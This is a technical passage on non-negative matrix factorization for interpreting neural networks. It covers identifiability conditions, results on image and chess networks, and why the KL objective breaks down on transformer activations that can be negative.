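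Whether the components are parts depends strongly on which factor is made sparse. When Hoyer required a sparseness of 0.8 in the coefficients of Lee and Seung's faces and left W free, the components became whole faces, because each one had to account for more of an image. Parts obtained by imposing sparseness are therefore weaker evidence about the data than parts that appear without it. Requiring every feature to involve few neurons will produce such features whether or not the network's own features are that compact.

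Hoyer also gives an example of components that are local without being meaningful. When NMF was applied to small patches of natural scenes, with bright and dark contrast recorded separately, the components were round blobs. Oriented edges and lines, which most image processing uses as its basic elements, appeared only when Hoyer required a sparseness of 0.85 in the coefficients. *Non-negative sparse coding* combines non-negativity and sparseness from the start, on the view that parts depend on both.

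### Several factorizations of one table

Even features that look like parts may be only one of many equally good sets. For any invertible k × k matrix Q,

WH = (WQ)(Q⁻¹H),

so the features WQ with the coefficients Q⁻¹H fit exactly as well as W with H. If negative numbers were allowed, every Q would give a valid alternative. NMF accepts only those for which both new factors are non-negative. Some choices of Q merely reorder or rescale the features, and these are harmless. Gillis and Rajkó (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, call an exact factorization identifiable if there are no other alternatives with the same k.

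The small activation table from the first section shows how non-negativity can rule out the rest. Its features were (2, 1, 0), labelled "animals", and (0, 1, 3), labelled "vehicles". Adding t units of "animals" to "vehicles" gives (2t, 1 + t, 3). To keep the product unchanged, the coefficient of "animals" on each token must fall by t times the coefficient of "vehicles". On "truck" these coefficients are 0 and 2, so the first would become −2t, which NMF does not allow. Subtracting "animals" from "vehicles" instead would give neuron 1 a negative weight. Similarly, adding "vehicles" to "animals" would make a coefficient negative on "kitten", and subtracting it would give neuron 3 a negative weight, so the factorization is identifiable.

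Without "truck" in the data, "vehicles" is active only on "jaguar", and any t from 0 to 2 is allowed. At t = 2 the second feature is (4, 3, 3), which is the whole activation pattern for "jaguar", and a researcher would label it "jaguars" instead of "vehicles". The divergence is zero for either version, and the random start determines which one the updates reach.

Gillis and Rajkó show that a factorization with two features is identifiable if and only if each feature involves a neuron that the other leaves out and is active on a token where the other is not. With more features, identifiability still requires that no feature's neurons include all of another's, and that no feature's tokens include all of another's. Concepts that form a hierarchy can violate the requirement on tokens. Every token about cats is also about animals, so if a network has a feature for each, NMF can mix some of the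 "animals" pattern into "cats" without worsening the fit.

Fu and colleagues give an example of mixed features, comparing the topics that two methods found in 1,683 news articles. A standard topic model, with no known guarantee of identifiability, spread words about the 1998 White House scandal across several topics. A method designed to be identifiable under mild conditions put those words in one topic.

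### Conditions for recovering the right parts

Donoho and Stodden, in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, asked when NMF recovers the parts that generated a set of images. They first considered how zeros affect uniqueness. One exact factorization uses every pixel as a separate component. If all the data values are well above zero, each component can also include a small amount of every other pixel and the factorization can remain exact, so there are infinitely many solutions. With fewer components, a strictly positive data matrix can still have a unique factorization, but only if W and H contain enough zeros.

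Donoho and Stodden then describe a kind of image collection for which they conclude that NMF must find the true parts. It obeys three rules:

- Every image is a sum of non-negative parts, each of which appears in one of several positions.
- Each part in each position has a pixel that lights up for it and for nothing else.
- The collection contains every combination of positions.

(Very small collections are an exception. With two parts in two positions each, there are only four images, and these could themselves serve as the four components.)

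Donoho and Stodden tested the theory on a stick figure called Swimmer, which has a torso of 12 pixels and four limbs of 6 pixels each. Each limb has four possible positions, which makes 4⁴ = 256 images and 16 limb positions to recover. Lee and Seung's algorithm found all 16, but several of the components also contained traces of the torso.

The torso violates the rules because it is present in every image and never moves. Each image shows exactly one position of each limb, so attaching the torso to all four positions of the left arm gives the same sums as dividing it among the four limbs. Khalafyan, Allahverdyan and Hovhannisyan (2025), in *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause*, found that the division depended on the random start, even with 17 components, which is enough for the torso to have a separate one.

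In an activation matrix, neurons that fire on nearly every token could cause the same problem as the torso. NMF might spread this constant background over many features, and the same neurons would then rank highest in each of them. The rule about combinations is even harder to satisfy. With 100 concepts that can each be present or absent, a complete sample would need 2¹⁰⁰ kinds of token, and in real text many concepts almost always occur together or never do. But the three rules are sufficient conditions, and NMF can succeed without them.

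### Neurons and tokens with a single feature

The second of Donoho and Stodden's rules has a more general form, called separability, that does not require parts or positions. W is separable if every feature has at least one neuron that fires for that feature only. H is separable if every feature has at least one token that contains that feature only. If both are separable, the factorization is identifiable, though Gillis and Rajkó say that most data sets do not meet both conditions. The small activation table meets them, because neurons 1 and 3 each fire for only one feature, and "kitten" and "truck" each contain only one.

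The idea comes from remote sensing, where each column of V records the light reflected from the ground in one pixel, at many wavelengths, and the features are materials such as soil or water. Many images contain "pure pixels", which show a single material. If every feature has a pure pixel, the true features are already columns of V, up to scale. They are the columns that no non-negative combination of the others can reproduce, and Fu and colleagues describe efficient algorithms that search for them.

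A weaker condition than separability is also enough. With three features, dividing each token's coefficients by their total makes the token a point in a triangle whose corners are the pure features. Separability requires a token at each corner. The *sufficiently scattered* condition requires only that the region spanned by the tokens contain the largest circle that fits inside the triangle, plus a technical condition that excludes borderline cases. If both W and H satisfy it, the factorization is identifiable even without pure tokens or neurons. Checking the condition is NP-hard in general.

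Separability could hold in a trained network even if most neurons were polysemantic, because it needs only one single-feature neuron for each feature. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, describe polysemanticity as widespread in language models, but there are exceptions. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) examines neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that earlier research had linked to single concepts. It measures how far a few words stand out among all those that a neuron's output vector promotes or suppresses. By this measure, the median concept neuron ranked at the 90th percentile of random neurons from the same layers in Llama and at the 95th in OLMo. This supports the existence of specialised neurons, but it concerns what they write to the residual stream, whereas separability depends on when they fire.

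Such neurons appear to be rare for fine distinctions. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that in several 12-layer models, including GPT-2 and BERT, fewer than 1% of the MLP neurons in any layer were selective for one sense of a word over another. Results are more encouraging in simpler settings. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that when MLPs learned from clustered data, many neurons specialised in one cluster, and a substantial fraction of these fired predominantly on inputs from it. This still falls short of the definition, which requires "only" rather than "predominantly".

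The answer also depends on how fine the features are. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) points out that a unit that responds to both cats and dogs has one meaning at the level of mammals and two at the level of species. A factorization with few features might therefore have a one-feature neuron for "mammals", while one with many features might have none for "cats". NMF on activations usually uses far fewer features than there are neurons, which makes one-feature neurons more likely but the description coarser.

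For language, the more doubtful half of the condition is that each feature has a token on which it alone is active. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which trains image networks to produce non-negative features, assumes that each hidden class has at least one sample that belongs to no other class. The paper considers this plausible because one sample per class is enough. It may well be true of image patches, since a patch can show nothing but sky. But an MLP layer in a language model can respond at the same token to the word itself, its grammatical role, the language and the topic. Even with unlimited text, it is hard to imagine a token that activates a feature for sarcasm and no other feature.

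Some features can be identifiable even when others are not. Gillis and Rajkó prove that a single column of W is identifiable if some token contains only that feature and the neurons where the feature is zero are enough to tell the other features apart. This second condition requires the rows of W for those neurons to have rank k − 1. A researcher might therefore be able to trust a feature for sky even if the features for different kinds of animal were not uniquely determined.

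All these results assume an exact fit, and Khalafyan and colleagues warn that a small perturbation can move data out of the classes that have unique factorizations. They suggest choosing a rank at which the features barely change with noise or a new random start. They found such ranks around k = 26 for 400 face photographs and around k = 30 for a larger collection. This check is useful, but a feature can be stable without the network using it.

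The features NMF finds at one rank are also a poor guide to those it finds at the next. Zhang, Lu and Marron (2013), in *Nested Nonnegative Cone Analysis*, show that the space spanned by the features at a lower rank need not lie inside the space spanned at a higher rank. NMF may replace all ten of its features when the researcher asks for an eleventh, whereas PCA keeps its first ten components.

### More features than neurons

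If a layer is in superposition, it has more features than neurons, and plain NMF cannot be guaranteed to recover them, however good the data. When k equals the number of neurons, a perfect fit need not reveal anything, because W can be the identity matrix, which makes each neuron its own feature. When k is larger, the extra features can stay unused. The conditions for identifiability also fail, because k features cannot each have their own neuron when there are fewer than k neurons. The sufficiently scattered condition on W fails for a similar reason.

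Non-negative factors can fit the data perfectly without being the true features, as an example with two neurons and three concepts shows. Suppose each token contains exactly one concept, and the activations are (3, 1) for A, (1, 3) for B and (2, 2) for C. The three true features fit the data perfectly, with one active feature per token. The two features (3, 1) and (1, 3) also fit perfectly, with C as half of A plus half of B. So does the identity matrix, with all three concepts as mixtures of neuron 1 and neuron 2. The KL divergence and the squared error are both zero in all three cases, so changing the measure of misfit cannot identify the true features.

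The true features give a sparser description, since they need only one active feature per token. Sparse autoencoders rely on a preference for sparsity, but identifying features this way also requires certain conditions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features can be identifiable even when they outnumber the dimensions. The proof assumes that each data point contains few features, that two features seldom occur together, and that their directions are well separated. Concepts A, B and C do not meet the last assumption, because C points halfway between A and B.

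It is unclear whether real SAEs meet such conditions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls the question poorly understood, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that an SAE's extra width supplies candidate directions but does not establish that they are the model's own features. An SAE does at least have a criterion for choosing between exact fits, which non-negativity alone does not provide.

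### Concepts that silence neurons

The weights into a neuron can be negative, so a concept can lower a neuron's activation as well as raise it. Suppose two ReLU neurons both respond to concept A with an activation of 3, and concept B subtracts 2 from the second neuron's input. The activations are (3, 3) for A alone and (3, 1) for A with B. B alone leaves both neurons at zero, so its effect can be seen only when A is also present.

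The natural description has a feature (3, 3) for A and a feature (0, −2) for B, but NMF cannot use the second. It also cannot use the first at full strength when B is present, because the second neuron would then be at 3 instead of 1 and no other feature could lower it. NMF can fit the data exactly with the parts (3, 1) and (0, 2). A token with only A is the sum of the two parts, and a token with both A and B is the first part alone. The second part is active when A occurs without B, so it represents the absence of B.

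These parts are not the only option, since the neurons of the first include those of the second. The features (3, 3) and (1, 0) also fit. With them, a token that contains both concepts is

⅓ × (3, 3) + 2 × (1, 0) = (3, 1),

which makes it look as if B reduced A to a third of its strength and added a new pattern on neuron 1. In fact, neuron 1 did not change at all. A third solution simply uses (3, 3) and (3, 1), one feature for A without B and another for A with B. None of the three has a feature for B that is separate from A. A factorization that allowed negative numbers in W could store B as (0, −2), but it would also lose the constraint on W that rules out many choices of Q, so its features would be harder to identify.

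## Results on networks whose activations are never negative

NMF applies directly to layers that end in a ReLU, and most of the early evidence about NMF on trained networks comes from such layers, usually in convolutional image networks. Each layer of these networks outputs a height × width × channels block of numbers, where the height and width are those of a grid laid over the image and the channels are the network's detectors.

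The flattened block has a column for each grid position and a row for each channel. A 14 × 14 grid with 512 channels gives 196 columns of 512 numbers, and a hundred such images placed side by side give 19,600 columns. After the factorization, each row of H holds one feature's coefficients for every position in every image, so the researcher can reshape the row into grids and view them as heat maps of where the feature is active.

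Flattening discards the layout of the image. As Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, point out, shuffling the positions would not affect the factorization. If a heat map still covers one connected region, NMF did not impose that. (Some of the smoothness comes from the network, because neighbouring positions respond to overlapping patches of the image.)

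### Groups of neurons in one photograph

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* used NMF to reduce the neurons in a layer of GoogLeNet, an image network also called Inception v1, to a handful of groups, few enough to look at. A layer has tens of thousands of neurons if each channel at each position counts separately. The accompanying code, which uses the visualization library Lucid, factors the activations for a photograph of a dog and a cat into six groups.

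The code also estimates how much each group raised or lowered the network's score for a class. It multiplies the group's activations by the slope of the score with respect to those activations and adds up the results. The two leftmost groups in the photograph contributed about +3.7 and +3.8 to "Labrador retriever" and slightly lowered "tiger cat". The two rightmost groups contributed +1.2 and +0.8 to "tiger cat" and lowered "Labrador retriever".

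These numbers describe how the network uses the groups, not just what the groups look like, but they are linear estimates, and the code does not check them by removing a group. The article's preference for NMF has weaker support. It reports that the groups seem more independent and meaningful than those found without the non-negativity constraint, but the writers base this on experience and did not measure it. They also needed a new set of groups for every image, so they could not show that a group meant the same thing in other images.

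### Finding objects and their parts

Collins and colleagues factored many images together, so each feature is one pattern of channels shared by all the images. They used networks trained to classify photographs, mostly the VGG family, and compared the resulting heat maps with regions people outlined.

They first used iCoseg, a collection of small photo sets that each show the same subject on one occasion. They chose five sets of 5 to 41 images each and labelled the parts by hand. In the photographs of a gymnast, a single feature covered most of the body. With k = 2, the features separated the midsection from the limbs. With k = 3, they separated the arms from the legs, and with k = 4, one feature covered the beam. The method also found parts of the Taj Mahal, although the network's training labels included no class for it.

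The score was intersection over union (IoU), the area where the heat map and the labelled region overlap divided by the total area they cover together. At k = 4, the elephants' features scored 58% for torso, back and head together, 36% for the head alone, 20% for the torso and 16% for the legs. The heat maps are coarse because deep layers have coarse grids, which lowers the scores for small parts. But Collins and colleagues labelled each feature with every part it covered more than half of, and they used the same annotations for labelling and scoring. This favours the method somewhat.

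For whole objects, they set k = 1 and sharpened the heat maps with a procedure that also uses the image itself. They describe the results as comparable with those of earlier specialised methods, but the scores varied widely. The single feature scored 76% on the elephants, against an earlier best of 75%, and did well on the pyramids. It was far behind on the Taj Mahal (51% against 91%), the gymnast (52% against 94%) and the Statue of Liberty (62% against 94%).

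The larger test used PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 20 object classes with 69 to 2,008 images each. Collins and colleagues drew a box around the largest connected region of the heat map and counted it as correct if its IoU with a true box exceeded 50%. On average, 42.9% of the boxes were correct without sharpening and 43.5% with it, compared with 42.0% for the best earlier method. The rate was 79% for cats and 4% for chairs.

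However, this result is weak evidence about NMF, because it also comes from k = 1, where the non-negativity constraint has no effect. If a researcher fits V as the product of one column and one row and allows negative numbers in both, replacing every number in the two factors with its absolute value cannot move any entry of the product further from V, since V has no negative entries. The best unrestricted fit can therefore always be non-negative, and the first component of PCA, in the uncentred version that Collins and colleagues describe, would give the same heat map.

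The constraint does matter for parts, where k is larger. On photographs of cows, three features scored 45% for the head, 59% for the neck and torso, and 25% for the legs after sharpening, compared with 42%, 61% and 31% for a supervised method with built-in assumptions about the size and symmetry of parts. The supervised method did better on every part of the horses. Collins and colleagues named the three features after looking at only five of about 140 images, so the names carried over reasonably well to new photographs.

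These results show where a feature is active. A heat map that covers the elephant's head shows that the layer's activations distinguish heads from other things, but the network might base its answer on the texture of the skin.

### Removing a feature and watching the output

In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) went further by changing the features and running the rest of the network. Their method explains one class at a time, starting with images that the network assigns to that class. It includes misclassified images because the aim is to explain the model, not the labels. The method then cuts out random crops, enlarges them to the network's input size, and averages each channel over the grid. Averages of non-negative numbers are non-negative, so each crop gives a valid column of V. They used k = 25 throughout.

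The features can also describe an image that was not part of the factorization. For a new column of activations v, the method keeps W fixed and solves

minimise ‖v − Wh‖² over all h with no negative entries,

which is a *non-negative least squares* problem. It is convex, so unlike the full factorization it has no poor local optima. The same 25 features can then explain every image of the class, whereas the groups in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* belonged to a single photograph.

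Some features are hard to name because they mix several concepts. Fel and colleagues attribute this partly to depth, since a classifier tends to merge everything belonging to a class in the layers near the output. To separate the concepts, they take the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for the feature, record their activations at an earlier layer, and factor those activations. This produces sub-concepts, which the researcher can split again in the same way.

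To find out which features matter to the network, the method multiplies each coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, called a mask, rebuilds the activations from W and the masked coefficients, and passes them through the remaining layers. If Y is the resulting class score, the importance of feature s is its *total Sobol index*:

Sₛ = E[Var(Y | all masks except s)] / Var(Y).

The numerator is the average variance that remains when only the mask of feature s varies. For example, if the score were three times the first mask plus the second, the variances would be in the ratio 9 to 1, and the indices would be 0.9 and 0.1. If the later layers do not use a feature, its index is zero.

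In one example, the network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as a shovel. The two most influential features seemed to represent dirt and ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow. These features plausibly explain the mistake, and a heat map of important pixels would not have revealed them.

Fel and colleagues tested the importance scores on 100,000 ImageNet images, with five random seeds. They removed features in order of importance and recorded how fast the class score fell, then added them back in the same order. Ranking the features by Sobol index changed the score faster than ranking them by an older measure based on slopes. The tests are causal because they change the activations and observe the output. But the Sobol ranking also did better when the features came from PCA and two other factorization methods, so the result supports the ranking method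 more than it supports NMF.

The interventions are also limited because they start from the reconstruction WH, which leaves out whatever the 25 features fail to capture. Removing a feature can show that it affects the score, but not that its name is right. The "ski pants" feature might respond to some other property that those crops share, and removing it would change the score just as much.

Another approach factors a table of intervention effects. Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Knowledge Discovery from Layered Neural Networks based on Non-negative Task Decomposition*, described each hidden unit by two sets of effects. They replaced one input at a time with its average and measured how much the unit changed, then replaced the unit with its average and measured how much each output changed. Every entry is a root-mean-square difference, so the table is non-negative whatever the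 signs of the activations. When they trained a network on data from three small independent networks, NMF sorted its hidden units into three groups matching those networks. However, the table records only the sizes of the effects, so the groups do not show whether an input raises or lowers an output.

### Whether people can use the features

Because a feature can matter to the network without helping a person understand the network, Fel and colleagues tested whether their explanations helped online participants predict the network's answers. In each of three sessions, a participant studied five images with the network's answers and explanations, then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without explanations. The utility score is the participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who had seen no explanations, so a score above 1 means that the explanations helped.

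| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without heat maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

ACE is an earlier method that clusters segments of images, and Grad-CAM highlights the regions that influenced an answer. The first task used a biased classifier. After the last session, participants with CRAFT correctly predicted 95.5% of its answers, compared with 62.9% for those without explanations. The second task used a classifier whose strategy is hard for a non-expert to see. The third concerned complicated mistakes. No method helped on that task, and participants with CRAFT did worse than those with no explanations.

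The first two results are the best evidence that NMF features can give people accurate information about a network, because participants had to predict the network's behaviour and not just agree with a label. These results do not show how much of the benefit came from non-negativity, since CRAFT differs from ACE in several other ways. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) compared a range of matrix factorizations more directly, within one framework, in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*. They found that NMF was the best for both interpretability and fidelity to the original model, in computational tests and with human subjects.

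A smaller experiment by Fel and colleagues tested only whether the features look coherent. Participants saw five crops from one class and had to find the one that came from a different feature. Machine-learning experts chose correctly in 70% of cases and other people in 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. For sub-concepts from the earlier layer, the two groups' scores rose to 75% and 67%, though only the second increase was statistically significant. When Fel and colleagues ran the method on a network with random weights, the features mostly reflected the colours of the crops, so the more meaningful features depend on what the network has learned.

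### Chess positions

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. That makes it a harder case than a network trained on human labels, because nobody gave it human categories to learn. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) mainly tested whether known chess concepts could be predicted from AlphaZero's activations. They also used NMF to look for concepts they had not thought to test.

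The network has 20 blocks of layers, each of which outputs 256 channels for every square of the board. Each block adds its result to the previous block's output and applies a ReLU to the sum, so its output is never negative, even if the result it adds is. The residual stream of a transformer has no such ReLU. McGrath and colleagues took 10,000 positions of 64 squares each, which gave a 256 × 640,000 matrix for each block. They factored each matrix separately with k = 36, for a total of 720 features, and drew each feature's coefficients on the board.

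Some of the features in early blocks were easy to read. One in the first block marked squares that the player's pieces could reach by moving up to three squares diagonally towards the upper right. Similar features in later blocks covered longer moves. This makes sense because each layer combines information only from adjacent squares, so the network needs several layers to follow a bishop across the board. A feature in the third block appeared to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would be useful for working out exchanges. Another seemed to mark good moves for the player, with a high value on a square where the opponent had left a queen undefended.

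Most features in the later blocks remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of features, that activations deep in the network may no longer correspond to their squares on the board, or that the features may be too complex to understand without tracing them back to earlier blocks. These possibilities call for different remedies, and the factorization provides no way to distinguish them.

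The readable features are also selected examples. McGrath and colleagues checked their interpretations against randomly chosen positions and found that the interpretations held in most cases. They did not change any feature to see whether AlphaZero would choose a different move, so the evidence concerns what the features look like rather than how the network uses them. They say that an interpretation is definitive only after quantitative validation, ideally by intervening on the input.

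### Squared error in every case

None of these results come from minimizing the KL divergence. Collins and colleagues, Fel and colleagues, and McGrath and colleagues all state squared error as their objective. Collins and colleagues and Watanabe and colleagues used Lee and Seung's multiplicative updates for squared error, not the ones for KL.

The neuron groups in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* almost certainly come from minimizing squared error too. The code calls the NMF routine of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, without specifying a loss. According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *NMF*, the default is squared error, and using KL requires selecting both that loss and the multiplicative-update solver.

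*FACE* (2025) fits the activations with squared error and adds the ordinary KL divergence between the classifier's predicted probabilities before and after the reconstruction. It adds this term because activations rebuilt from a few features can be close to the originals and still lead the classifier to a different answer. The KL term compares the network's outputs, so it does not change how the fit weighs one neuron's error against another's.

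No published study appears to fit network activations with the KL objective, so the evidence for NMF on activations does not support KL in particular. KL might produce better features than squared error, worse ones, or similar ones, as Lee and Seung found for faces. The earlier benchmarks on sparse tables give some reason to expect a difference in ReLU layers, but they measured divergence and speed, not interpretability.

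For a single feature, simple algebra shows how the two objectives differ. The best KL fit with k = 1 is

Yᵢⱼ = (total of row i) × (total of column j) / (total of V),

so the heat map is just the total activation at each position. Under squared error, each position's coefficient is instead a weighted total, in which the channels that dominate the feature count for more. Suppose a layer has two channels, with activations of (5, 0) at two positions and (3, 3) at a third. The KL coefficients are in the ratio 5 : 5 : 6, so the third position is the brightest. The squared-error feature is about (1, 0.17), which gives coefficients in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3.5 and makes the third position the dimmest. The PASCAL VOC test could therefore come out differently with KL, and rerunning it would be cheap.

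### Few features, and names chosen by eye

The ranks in these studies are small. The AlphaZero study factorized 256 channels into 36 features, and Collins and colleagues found the best match with labelled parts at three to five features. That optimum depends partly on the labels. At k = 3, two features for motorbikes both matched "wheel". The heat maps showed that one covered the top of the wheel and the other the bottom, but the annotations did not distinguish between them.

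CRAFT avoids the limit on rank to some extent by factoring each class separately. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) describes an interactive demonstration covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes. At 25 features per class, that would be 25,000 features, which is more than the number of channels in any layer of the network. But nothing makes the features consistent across classes, so "grass" in one class may be a different pattern from "grass" in another. None of the studies tested a single factorization with hundreds of features on varied inputs, which is closer to what a language model would require.

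Features of images and chess boards are also unusually easy to name, because the researcher can view the coefficients for each position as a picture. For text, the researcher has to guess what a list of tokens has in common. Fel and colleagues admit that some concepts are hard to label even with pictures, and that the process can encourage confirmation bias. Their importance tests do not remove this risk, because they test the feature rather than its name.

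*Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey of methods for explaining neurons in language models, found no research that had applied matrix factorization to these models. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers who later applied it to networks with signed activations mostly chose semi-NMF, which allows negative numbers in W. Plain NMF, with either loss, has therefore been little tested on language models, even those whose MLP layers end in a ReLU and would satisfy its conditions.

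## Where transformer activations go negative, and how the KL objective fails there

Plain NMF requires a matrix with no negative entries, and whether a transformer's activations meet this requirement depends on where the researcher reads them. In *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery*, Kowal, Dave and colleagues (2024) rule out NMF for all transformers because their activation function, GELU, produces negative values. This is too broad, because some transformers use ReLU and every transformer has some internal values that are never negative. It also understates the problem in most current language models, where negative activations can be as large as positive ones.

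### The sign at each location

GELU and SiLU (also called Swish) are smooth relatives of ReLU. For an input x,

GELU(x) = x Φ(x) and SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e⁻ˣ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Both functions return large positive inputs almost unchanged and turn very negative inputs into almost zero. In between, the output dips below zero. GELU's minimum is about −0.17, at x ≈ −0.75, and SiLU's is about −0.28, at x ≈ −1.28.

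Most recent models add a gate. Each neuron then has two input vectors, gᵢ and kᵢ, and computes

aᵢ = SiLU(gᵢ · r) × (kᵢ · r),

where r is again the residual stream. This design is SwiGLU. As *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) sets out, GeGLU uses GELU in the first factor and ReGLU uses ReLU. In all three, the second factor passes through no activation function, so it can be any number, and so can the product. A ReLU in the gate therefore doesn't make the activations non-negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, ran the language model OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens and recorded activations from −5.12 to 3.48 for a single neuron.

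| Where the researcher reads | Possible values |
|---|---|
| ReLU or squared ReLU, no gate | 0 and above |
| GELU, no gate | about −0.17 and above |
| SiLU, no gate | about −0.28 and above |
| SwiGLU, GeGLU or ReGLU | any |
| Attention weights | 0 to 1 |
| Attention output | any |
| Residual stream | any |

Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the current one. They are never negative and sum to 1 for each token, so the KL divergence suits them well. But they only show where information comes from. The information itself is in the attention output, which is a weighted average of vectors with entries of both signs. The residual stream also has entries of both signs, even in a transformer with ReLU neurons, because each non-negative activation aᵢ multiplies an output vector pᵢ that can have entries of either sign.

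Among open models, OPT uses ReLU and Pythia uses GELU without a gate, according to Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*. Gated layers are the norm in current language models, according to *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026). Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, examined 12 models from the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Gemma families. The two Gemma models used GeGLU and the rest used SwiGLU. A researcher who wants to use NMF on unmodified MLP activations therefore has to pick an older or less typical model.

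In a gated layer, the researcher could also record only the first factor, SiLU(gᵢ · r), which never falls below −0.28. This would make the table nearly non-negative, but the gate value alone doesn't determine whether the neuron adds pᵢ to the residual stream or subtracts it. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) instead records the full product in Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, just before the layer's last matrix, which matches the definition of aᵢ used here.

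### Why no best fit exists

The KL cost of one entry, v log(v/y) − v + y, contains the logarithm of v/y, which is undefined when v is negative and y is positive. The Poisson interpretation fails too, since no count can be −0.17. The undefined part does not involve the reconstruction y, however, and a fitting procedure needs only the terms that do. For negative v, those terms are

−v log y + y = |v| log y + y.

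For v = −0.17, this expression equals 1 at y = 1, −0.29 at y = 0.1 and −2.35 at y = 10⁻⁶. Its slope, 1 + |v|/y, is positive for every y > 0, so it keeps falling as y approaches zero. It has no lower bound, so no value of y minimizes it.

With two or more features, one entry of WH can always approach zero without forcing others to do the same, even though entries share features and coefficients. Suppose neuron i has a negative activation on token j. Let feature 1 have a weight of 1 on every neuron, and let feature 2 be the same except for a weight of 0 on neuron i. Let every token have a coefficient of 1 for both features, except that token j has a small positive coefficient δ for feature 1. Any other features have coefficients of 0. The reconstruction of neuron i on token j is then δ, and every other entry of WH is at least 1. As δ shrinks, the negative entry's term in the KL objective decreases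 without limit while all the other terms stay bounded, so the objective has no minimum.

The factors in this proof are useless as a description of the data, but for a small enough δ they score better than any given sensible factorization. A single negative entry is enough to cause this, however many positive entries there are. By contrast, Hien and Gillis state that a best factorization always exists for non-negative data.

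The tiny floor ε that practitioners place under the factors doesn't solve the problem. If reconstructed values can't fall below 10⁻¹⁶, for example, an activation of −5 can still lower the objective by about 184, and each tenfold reduction in the floor allows a further decrease of 11.5. The objective would have a minimum, but its location would depend on a number the researcher chose for numerical convenience.

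With only one feature, however, the objective without its undefined terms has a minimum if every row and column of V has a positive total. At that minimum, each entry of the approximation equals its row total times its column total, divided by the grand total. An entry can approach zero only if its whole row or column does, and then the positive entries of V in that row or column raise the objective more than the negative ones lower it.

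### A broken update

The multiplicative rules fail in a different way. Take the two features from the earlier worked example, (1, 1) and (0, 1), again with h = (1, 1), so that the reconstruction is (1, 2). This time the activations are v = (4, −0.17), where the second neuron is at the bottom of GELU's dip. The update gives

h₁ = 1 × [4/1 + (−0.17)/2] / 2 ≈ 1.96

h₂ = 1 × [(−0.17)/2] / 1 = −0.085.

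The second feature contributes only to the second neuron, so it receives half of −0.17 with nothing to offset it. Its coefficient becomes negative, so H is no longer a valid NMF factor.

If the program holds W fixed and keeps updating H, the second coefficient becomes 0.0077, then −0.0007, and so on, changing sign each time as it shrinks. The coefficients converge to (1.915, 0), which is the best non-negative answer for these two features, so a researcher who looked only at the final values might not notice a problem. But the full procedure updates W after each update of H, so the negative coefficient would also enter that calculation.

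Larger negative values, which only gated layers produce, do more damage. With v = (4, −3), the first update gives h = (1.25, −1.5), and the reconstruction of the second neuron is −0.25. Its logarithm is undefined too. The arithmetic still runs, though, and further updates approach h = (4, −7), which fits the data exactly:

4 × (1, 1) − 7 × (0, 1) = (4, −3).

The program has found a perfect fit by subtracting one feature from another, which is what NMF exists to prevent.

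### When nothing visibly breaks

A coefficient becomes negative only if the negative terms in its multiplier outweigh the positive ones. In a layer with thousands of neurons, a feature often involves enough positive activations to keep the multiplier above zero. W and H then stay non-negative, and the program returns factors that look normal.

Whether the researcher gets a warning depends on the software. *Algorithms for Non-Negative Matrix Factorization on Noisy Data With Negative Values* (Green and Bailey, 2023) reports that scikit-learn stops with an error if the input contains a negative number, while NonnegMFPy replaces negative numbers with zeros. But the update rules take only a few lines to write, and a researcher's own code may not check for negative values. If that code monitors the sum of y − v log y, which omits the terms that depend only on the data, it will print finite numbers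 even when some values of v are negative.

Negative activations can still badly distort the reconstruction. After every update of H, each column of WH has the same total as the matching column of V, even when some entries are negative. In an invented example, a GELU layer has 10,000 neurons, and on some token 500 of them have an activation of 1 while the other 9,500 are at −0.05. The positive activations sum to 500 and the negative ones to −475, so the reconstruction has a total of only 25. Even if all of that went to the 500 active neurons, they would average 0.05 instead of 1. If the other neurons were at −0.06, the column total would be −70, and at least one coefficient would have to be negative. Checking the column totals of V before starting is therefore a quick way to detect some failures, though positive totals do not guarantee success.

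The proof that the divergence never rises also no longer applies, since it holds only for non-negative activations, and the objective can in fact rise. For example, with three neurons whose activations are (4, 4, −5) and the features (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the update takes h = (0.8, 0.7) to about (0.67, 0.83). Both coefficients are still positive, but the objective, without its undefined terms, has risen from 7.35 to 7.38. It rises again at each of the next four updates as the two coefficients swing further apart, and at the sixth update one of them becomes negative.

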